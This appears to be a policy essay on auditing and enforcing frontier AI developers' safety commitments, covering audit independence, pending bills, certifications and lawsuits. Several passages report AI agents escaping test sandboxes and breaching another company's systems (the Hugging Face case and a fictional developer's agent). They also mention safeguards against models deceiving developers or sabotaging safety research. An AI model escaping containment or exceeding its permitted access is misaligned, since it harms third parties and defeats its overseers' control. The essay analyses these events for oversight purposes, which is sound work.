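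Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year, but frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover three releases at once, and customers might already have stopped using the first two. One proposal keeps annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and adds extra audits after a serious incident, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automatic checks of logs, which must themselves be audited.

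A developer can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do everything, or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and can review confidential material without it leaving the premises, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on colleagues. A hired firm starts faster and seems more independent, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists for particular jobs. Monzo, a British bank, hired an outside firm in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. The same sequence would suit a developer with no audit staff. Developers who recruit auditors from their own testing teams need a cooling-off period, so that nobody audits a test they helped to design.

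### Who chooses and pays the outside auditor

Under the accord, each company is to pick and pay its own auditor by the end of December. The auditor knows that the company can hire somebody more agreeable next year.

Financial auditors have long had the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the choice of auditor at listed companies from managers to the board's audit committee. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors. An AI developer could adopt the first two rules now by letting its board safety committee hire the auditor and by refusing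 any firm that sells it other services.

#### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the pollution regulator. Plants used to choose their auditors and pay them directly.

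Esther Duflo and three other economists, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
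- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ), and the worst polluters cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from the rules rather than the character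 of the auditors. Gujarat's regulator ordered random assignment for the whole scheme in 2015.

Because the researchers changed four things together, the main results don't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A technician can check an auditor's figure by putting a probe in a chimney, but nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that way. There are also only a handful of frontier developers and a few qualified auditors, so random assignment would have few possible pairings.

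Some claims in a safety certification, however, can be rechecked much like a chimney reading. A second auditor can use the logs to establish within days which build staff tested, or whether the filter was on for a particular customer in March. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors and sends a second team to repeat a few checks each year. Signing a false clean report would then carry some risk for the auditor.

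### What outside auditors may see

An honest auditor can still be wrong if they lack information. Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, from limited assurance, which means they checked less and found no sign of a problem. Gomez and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can judge only what the company intends to do. To judge what it does, the auditor also needs incident records and staff interviews, as well as test results and logs to check claims about models.

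Outside reviewers had very different access in three cases. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to do dangerous things, but METR worked from documents and did not test the model. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly through interviews, written answers and a checklist of assumptions. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, read the private reasoning of two OpenAI models, but only for a limited time and at a limited rate.

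Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions, since a thief with a copy of a model could use it without any filter. But a company can often protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises and computers, so a refusal to show ordinary incident records deserves suspicion. On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for laws that would place independent evaluators inside developers with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such evaluators would learn much more than visitors do. They would also work every day with the people they assess, so their employer should move them between companies every year or two.

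Access to records doesn't help auditors if the records don't exist. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late unless companies make records at the time of each decision and someone truly independent verifies them. A release file that staff assemble the week before an audit will usually look tidy, so auditors should check when each document was created as well as what it contains.

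The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the institute's Nat Purser says that as models grow more powerful, it becomes harder to understand why they do what they do. This is less of a problem for audits of people's conduct than for evaluations of models, because an engineer can still explain who switched off a filter.

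### Audits that the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so a developer that fails to follow its framework in the spring of 2027 could finish the year without a required outside audit.

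The FRONTIER Act, a bill that went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create two separate nationwide checks.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the company substantially follow its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and repairs reduce the risk enough? |
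| Who does it | A competent third party that the developer hires | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed and the developer hires |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |

The developer and its annual auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make a payment or its size depend on the audit's result. This prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but the developer can still drop a strict auditor after one year. The Gujarat auditors shaded their reports in a system where plants could choose their auditors. The bill also leaves most conflict of interest rules for verifiers to later regulations.

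The auditor is allowed access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can forbid notes or copies and require that the work be done on its premises. A verifier must state in its report any material limit on its access, but the rules for the annual audit require only a description of the method and the information reviewed. Readers of the audit may therefore not learn what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

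Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, asks what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. She says outside testers alone can't change how companies behave (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The July bill partly addresses this for the largest developers. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, still wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

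*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo counts outside audits among the few ideas that both large developers and safety advocates favour. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill and planned to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. By 4 December she had a revised version without its Republican co-author. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two new rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their fees, but the government might struggle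 to recruit enough of them.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The FRONTIER Act's two checks can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose the fictional developer's testers gave the volunteers only one afternoon with the model, and the group with the model did 12% better than the group with a search engine. The policy requires a filter at 20%, so the company releases the model without one. A compliance auditor confirms that staff ran the test on the right build and applied the limit correctly, so the company passes. A verifier would ask whether one afternoon is long enough, and whether 20% is too high for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

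A company can make a compliance audit easier to pass by keeping its framework vague. Checking whether the framework is adequate removes that advantage but requires much harder judgments. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the benchmark is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to estimate either. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that hope to justify a great deal of danger, and two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about whether it does. Since the developer picks its verifier from the licensed ones, it can look for a more optimistic one.

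The July text contains some protection against this. The Commerce Department could order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it means the main risk for a careless verifier is losing its licence, often after the harm has happened.

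### The standards body that developers plan

Two clean audit reports may mean different things if each developer writes its own standard. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, names the planned body and notes that the developers had first wanted federal oversight. They were going ahead without federal oversight by the time of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

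The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A body without government oversight would lack both, so members could leave if they disliked a ruling.

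Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects the industry to provide most of the money. FINRA's members also fund it, so industry funding need not ruin such a body, but it does make an outside check on the body's decisions more important. The Canadian developer Cohere has objected that the group could become a "cartel". Three rich companies could write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. They could also write standards that they already meet themselves, which would be cheaper and harder for outsiders to notice.

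Even so, the body could be useful if it kept its aims modest. It could define what counts as a completed test, set a common format for listing exceptions and keep a register of what each auditor was allowed to see. Directors could then compare reports from different companies without any agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

### Certificates from vendors

Most of the outside assurance that developers now show their customers has little to do with their frameworks. It comes in three main forms.

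**ISO/IEC 42001** is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It requires policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. An accredited firm checks the company and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller check every year. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The certifier confirms that a system for managing risk exists and works as the standard requires, but doesn't judge whether a particular safety limit, such as 20% on a biological weapons test, is set at the right level. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

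A **SOC 2** report is an accountant's report on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. It describes each test and any exceptions, so it is far more informative than the badge on a company's website.

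Model evaluations by outside specialists are the most direct check on the dangers that a safety framework addresses. Payment arrangements for these evaluations vary. For example, METR says it takes no fee from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits.

Gomez and colleagues found that security certificates and narrow evaluations support specific technical claims, but saw little evidence that anyone outside the companies checks compliance with safety frameworks. More certificates of the same kind won't give directors that outside check.

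### A valid certificate that misses the risk

In September an AI agent at the fictional developer gets out of a test environment, reaches the internet and reads private files on another company's servers. At the next meeting of the board safety committee, the chief executive points out that the developer has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report from a reputable firm. A director then asks five questions about the report.

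| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the report cover? | The chat product and the service through which customers use the models. The agent was running on a separate research cluster. |
| When? | 1 January to 30 June. Engineers built the test environment in August. |
| What could the auditors see? | Settings, access logs and staff for the systems covered. They saw no model tests. |
| What did the company leave out? | The cloud provider's controls, and every optional subject except confidentiality. |
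| Who chose and paid the firm? | The finance chief, who also bought software from it to prepare for the audit. |

The last answer is a reason to change firms, but it didn't cause the gap, since an incorruptible auditor would have produced the same clean report. Adding the research cluster to next year's report would help only a little, because SOC 2 tests mainly cover defenses against intruders, and here the company's own model broke into someone else's systems.

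The committee needs an audit of a different claim, that no test environment has an unapproved route to the internet. The auditors would take the list of environments from the network's records, not from the testing team, and try to reach the internet from each one themselves. They would repeat the audit after every major change to the network. The committee would hire them, and they would send their report to its chair and to management on the same day.

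## Who can enforce safety commitments and certifications

Suppose the auditors find that two of the fictional developer's test environments can still reach the internet. The board safety committee asks for repairs, and the chief executive postpones them until after a launch. The directors can replace the chief executive, and shareholders can sue if the company later loses money. If neither happens, someone outside the company has to enforce the commitment, and each possible enforcer has to prove something different.

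| Enforcer | What it has to prove | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general, under a frontier AI law | The developer broke a duty in that law, for example by not following its own framework | California's law has applied since January, and New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027 |
| State attorney general, under general law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice, or a public nuisance | California sued OpenAI on 16 November |
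| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | It has the power, but the accord gives it no role |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | A materially misleading statement to investors | Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave investors new claims |
| EU AI Office | A deliberate or negligent breach of the EU's AI Act | The EU has been able to fine developers since 2 August |
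| Private plaintiffs | A breach of law, and an injury of their own | Two suits are waiting for rulings in San Francisco |

### State attorneys general

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, though employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish a framework, breaks the one it published, doesn't report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so an honest mistake in a safety report would probably go unpunished.

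SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face breach because the harm was too small and the reporting rule excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which the breach began, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But OpenAI's duty to follow its safety framework applies even if no one is hurt, so the attorney general could still ask whether the company ran its tests as promised.

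New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by votes of 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman. Until audits begin in Illinois in 2028, the state will depend on what companies publish and employees report.

California has used older laws for its biggest case. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, complaining that the company had never confirmed that its test environment was in fact isolated. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* reports that Alabama later issued a subpoena. California also issued one, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating the breach, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena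 on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued about six weeks later. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The suit makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta can use that law to punish a breach of almost any other law, so he could use it to enforce SB 53. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. California courts have extended nuisance law to products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses. OpenAI can answer that it has repaired its test environment, whereas the paint was still on the walls.

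IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. That amount is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but a judge may count every misleading message as a violation. In 2020, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeals court cut to $302 million.

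No court has ruled on the claims against OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

California also has a financial reason to be lenient with developers. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a future attorney general might hesitate to bring such a case.

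### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

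OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because it reads the safeguards as applying only if a model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

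The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court has found that any developer breached SB 53. To win this case, the state would have to convince a judge that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly or, if the judge preferred OpenAI's reading, prove that the model had an ability OpenAI can't reliably measure. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but they are reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule.

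To avoid this risk, a company can write a vaguer framework. If the fictional developer promises a filter for every customer without a signed exemption, one log entry can prove a breach. If it promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk", the state needs experts to testify that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the company will bring its own. If it promises only that it "may" add safeguards, it is almost impossible for it to break the promise.

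The company can also change a clause it no longer wants to follow. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so on a literal reading the fictional developer could remove its time limit on exemptions, launch the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later. The law sets no standard for the quality of that justification.

SB 53's supporters see companies' freedom to write their own rules as part of the law's design. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law relies on companies to devise their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check the claims and learn what later laws should require. They also say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. A minimum level of detail would help the state more than a higher fine, because a fine has no effect unless someone can prove a breach.

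### The Federal Trade Commission and the accord

The FTC can act against a developer without an AI-specific law. It has long treated broken public promises, especially about privacy, as deceptive business practices, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order requiring the company to change its conduct. If the company breaks that order, it faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order.

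The argument over whether the accord has any force centers on the FTC's power. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, and that Trump, who called it "morally binding", praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". The Cato Institute argues that the accord can still have force because the companies made their commitments in public, which could allow the FTC to punish any that break them.

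Cato's argument is weak for the accord itself, which mostly records what the companies believe they should do, but stronger for their reports of what they have done. A company that announces on 31 December that it has hired an independent auditor is making a factual claim. If the auditor also sells the company software, the FTC could investigate that claim as misleading. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is easier when the customer is a hospital choosing a model than when it is someone using a free chatbot.

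The FTC may also be unwilling to bring the case. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and he would have to tolerate a suit over an agreement he presented as a success. When he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

Cato notes that nobody has decided which agency judges whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects the company from a lawsuit, or what the sanctions are. It fears that the government will improvise, and points out that the government has already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Cato also suggests that courts might one day treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which could count against even a developer that never signed it in a negligence suit. Settling that question would take years of litigation.

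Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. The critics have the better argument for now, because a statute can specify the duty, the penalty and the enforcer in advance, while the accord leaves all three to an administration that negotiated it with the companies.

### Securities regulators and investors

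People who bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus was materially misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone lied on purpose, and Anthropic couldn't defend itself by showing that it had been careful, although its directors could. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the offering, raising $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

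The investors would need a loss, which section 11 measures from the $83 offering price. The shares opened at $111.50, and investors could claim nothing while the price stays above $83. If it fell to $60 because staff had skipped tests that the prospectus described, investors could recover at most $23 on each of 980 million shares, or about $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. They would have at most three years from the offering to sue.

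Suits over later statements are harder, because investors have to prove intent or recklessness and identify a statement specific enough to be false. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," in a message printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Judges tend to treat such assurances as too general for an investor to rely on, but a claim that staff ran eight named tests before a release would be specific enough.

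The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case even if investors lost nothing. In 2022 Boeing paid the agency $200 million, and the company's former chief executive paid $1 million, over their reassuring statements about the 737 MAX after the crashes. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The case is a close precedent for one against an AI developer that plays down a safety problem it knows about.

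Securities law exists to inform investors, so a company can comply by disclosing a danger and continuing as before. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Investors who read this before buying shares will find it hard to claim that Anthropic hid the risk.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that alone is about $1 billion.

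The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a developer can't escape that duty by rewriting its safety framework. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, so it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

The Commission gained these powers four months ago, so nobody knows yet how it will use them against an American company. It's also unclear how far the powers apply to models that a developer uses only for research, like the one at the centre of the Hugging Face breach, because most of the duties concern models on the EU market.

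### The private suits over Hugging Face and loss of control

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering another company's systems without permission, or causing someone else to do so. LASST expects OpenAI to blame the agents, so it relies on a new section of the state's Civil Code that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

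That section removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI told its models to hack inside a test but didn't tell them to leave the test. The most useful evidence for LASST would be the warnings OpenAI received beforehand, from its employees and from earlier escapes.

LASST also has to show that the breach injured it, although the agents never accessed its computers. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna under the Unfair Competition Law. Hugging Face would not have this difficulty, but it isn't a plaintiff.

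LASST wants a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and make the company change its development practices. A judge could write the ban in a sentence and check whether OpenAI obeys it, but ordering changes to development would require the judge to decide how an AI developer should run its tests. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

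In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They want an injunction, since private plaintiffs can't collect damages or penalties under that law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as evidence, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The warnings help prove that the companies knew about the danger, but make it harder to argue that the companies hid it. If the suit succeeds, other executives may say less in public about the risks.

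### Would a fine change a developer's decision?

Suppose a developer has revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $96 million a week, and its framework requires a test that would delay a launch by a week. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than two hours of the developer's revenue.

That comparison overstates the profit from skipping the test, because a week's delay mostly postpones revenue, and the company keeps selling its old model in the meantime. The cost of the delay depends on the assumptions.

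| Assumption | Cost of one week's delay |
|---|---|
| The company loses all its revenue for the week | $96 million |
| A year's revenue arrives a week late, with interest at 10% a year | $9.6 million |
| The same, but only a fifth of revenue depends on the new model | $1.9 million |
| 1% of customers move to a rival for a year | $50 million |

If managers think there's a one in ten chance that the state will discover and prove the breach, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, far below every figure in the table.

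A daily penalty is more serious. At $1 million a day, a developer that sells the untested model for 90 days owes up to $90 million, nearly a week's revenue. With the same one in ten chance, the expected penalty is $9 million. That exceeds the third estimate and roughly matches the second, but managers who fear losing customers would still skip the test. The penalty would deter larger companies even less. Anthropic took in about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so $1 million a day is less than 1% of its revenue.

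An injunction can cost far more than a fine. If a court kept the new model off the market for three months, and it would have brought in a fifth of the revenue, the developer would lose up to $250 million. Reputation also matters, although it's hard to price. In the week that LASST sued, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, according to ABC News, although no court had ordered it to.

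### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Strict requirements would close much of the loophole for vague promises.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary order a company to stop developing, selling or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

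Anthropic has shared a draft bill of its own with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also require safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews. But the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. Both bills set the threshold at roughly the scale of harm that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and the Hugging Face breach would have fallen far below that.

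A wrong decision by the Secretary under the FRONTIER Act could keep a safe model off the market for weeks before anyone corrects it, while Anthropic's draft would leave a dangerous model in use until the government convinces a judge. Courts can issue emergency orders within a day or two, so that delay might be short. The harder part for the government would be explaining a technical danger to a judge while the company's experts, who know the model better, disagree. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule because it clashed with the Pentagon and faced export controls this year. Still, Cato's worry about improvised sanctions is a good reason to involve a court.

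Both bills would override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 by name. Generally applicable laws would survive, so California's current suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for the larger federal penalties. But states could no longer set stricter rules if federal officials set weak minimums or chose not to update them. Bonta has opposed three earlier federal attempts to block state regulation of AI.

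Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, Saxena reports, but he is no longer a co-author of Trahan's latest version. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. California's law will probably remain the main American safeguard well into 2027.

### Should a false certification be a crime?

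Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on the company. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, executives who knowingly sign a false certificate can also be imprisoned for up to ten years, or up to 20 if they act wilfully.

Prosecutors have rarely needed the offence of false certification, because if they can show that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually also prove securities or wire fraud, which already carry long sentences. Without that proof, the certification and fraud charges both fail, as they did against HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy. Weston Smith, one of the HealthSouth finance chiefs who admitted the fraud, also pleaded guilty to false certification and received a 27-month sentence.

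A specific offence of false certification would matter more for AI safety than for financial reporting, because an executive who lies to the board about a safety test may not have defrauded anyone. Lying to the federal government is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A false certificate could therefore lead to prosecution if the developer sent it to the Commerce Department, but would be much less likely to if it went only to the directors.

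Two prosecutions from other industries suggest that deception is easier to prove when it can be measured than when the case depends on intent. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, received seven years in prison in 2017 for helping to deceive regulators about software that cheated emissions tests. Measuring the cars' exhaust on the road could demonstrate the cheating. In 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot accused of misleading the regulator about the 737 MAX's software, in a case that depended on what he had known and meant. Prosecutors charged no senior Boeing executive over the 737 MAX crashes.

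A criminal penalty should cover only knowingly false statements about checkable facts, such as which build the testers used or whether the filter was on. If it also covered honest judgments that a safeguard was adequate, engineers would refuse to sign any useful certification.

Taking back pay is a better remedy than prison when an executive didn't know about a violation. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the Securities and Exchange Commission recover a chief executive's bonuses after misconduct leads to false accounts, even if the chief executive took no part in it. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million, although the agency hadn't accused him of fraud. A similar rule at an AI developer would take back the launch bonus of any executive who certified a release after staff skipped a required test. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the executive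 knew about the skipped test, and executives would have a reason to check that the required tests had been done before signing.

States might not wait for such a rule. The Florida Attorney General is already trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the state calls his "reckless and willful conduct" at OpenAI. That case concerns how he ran the company, because he signed no safety certification that Florida could use against him.
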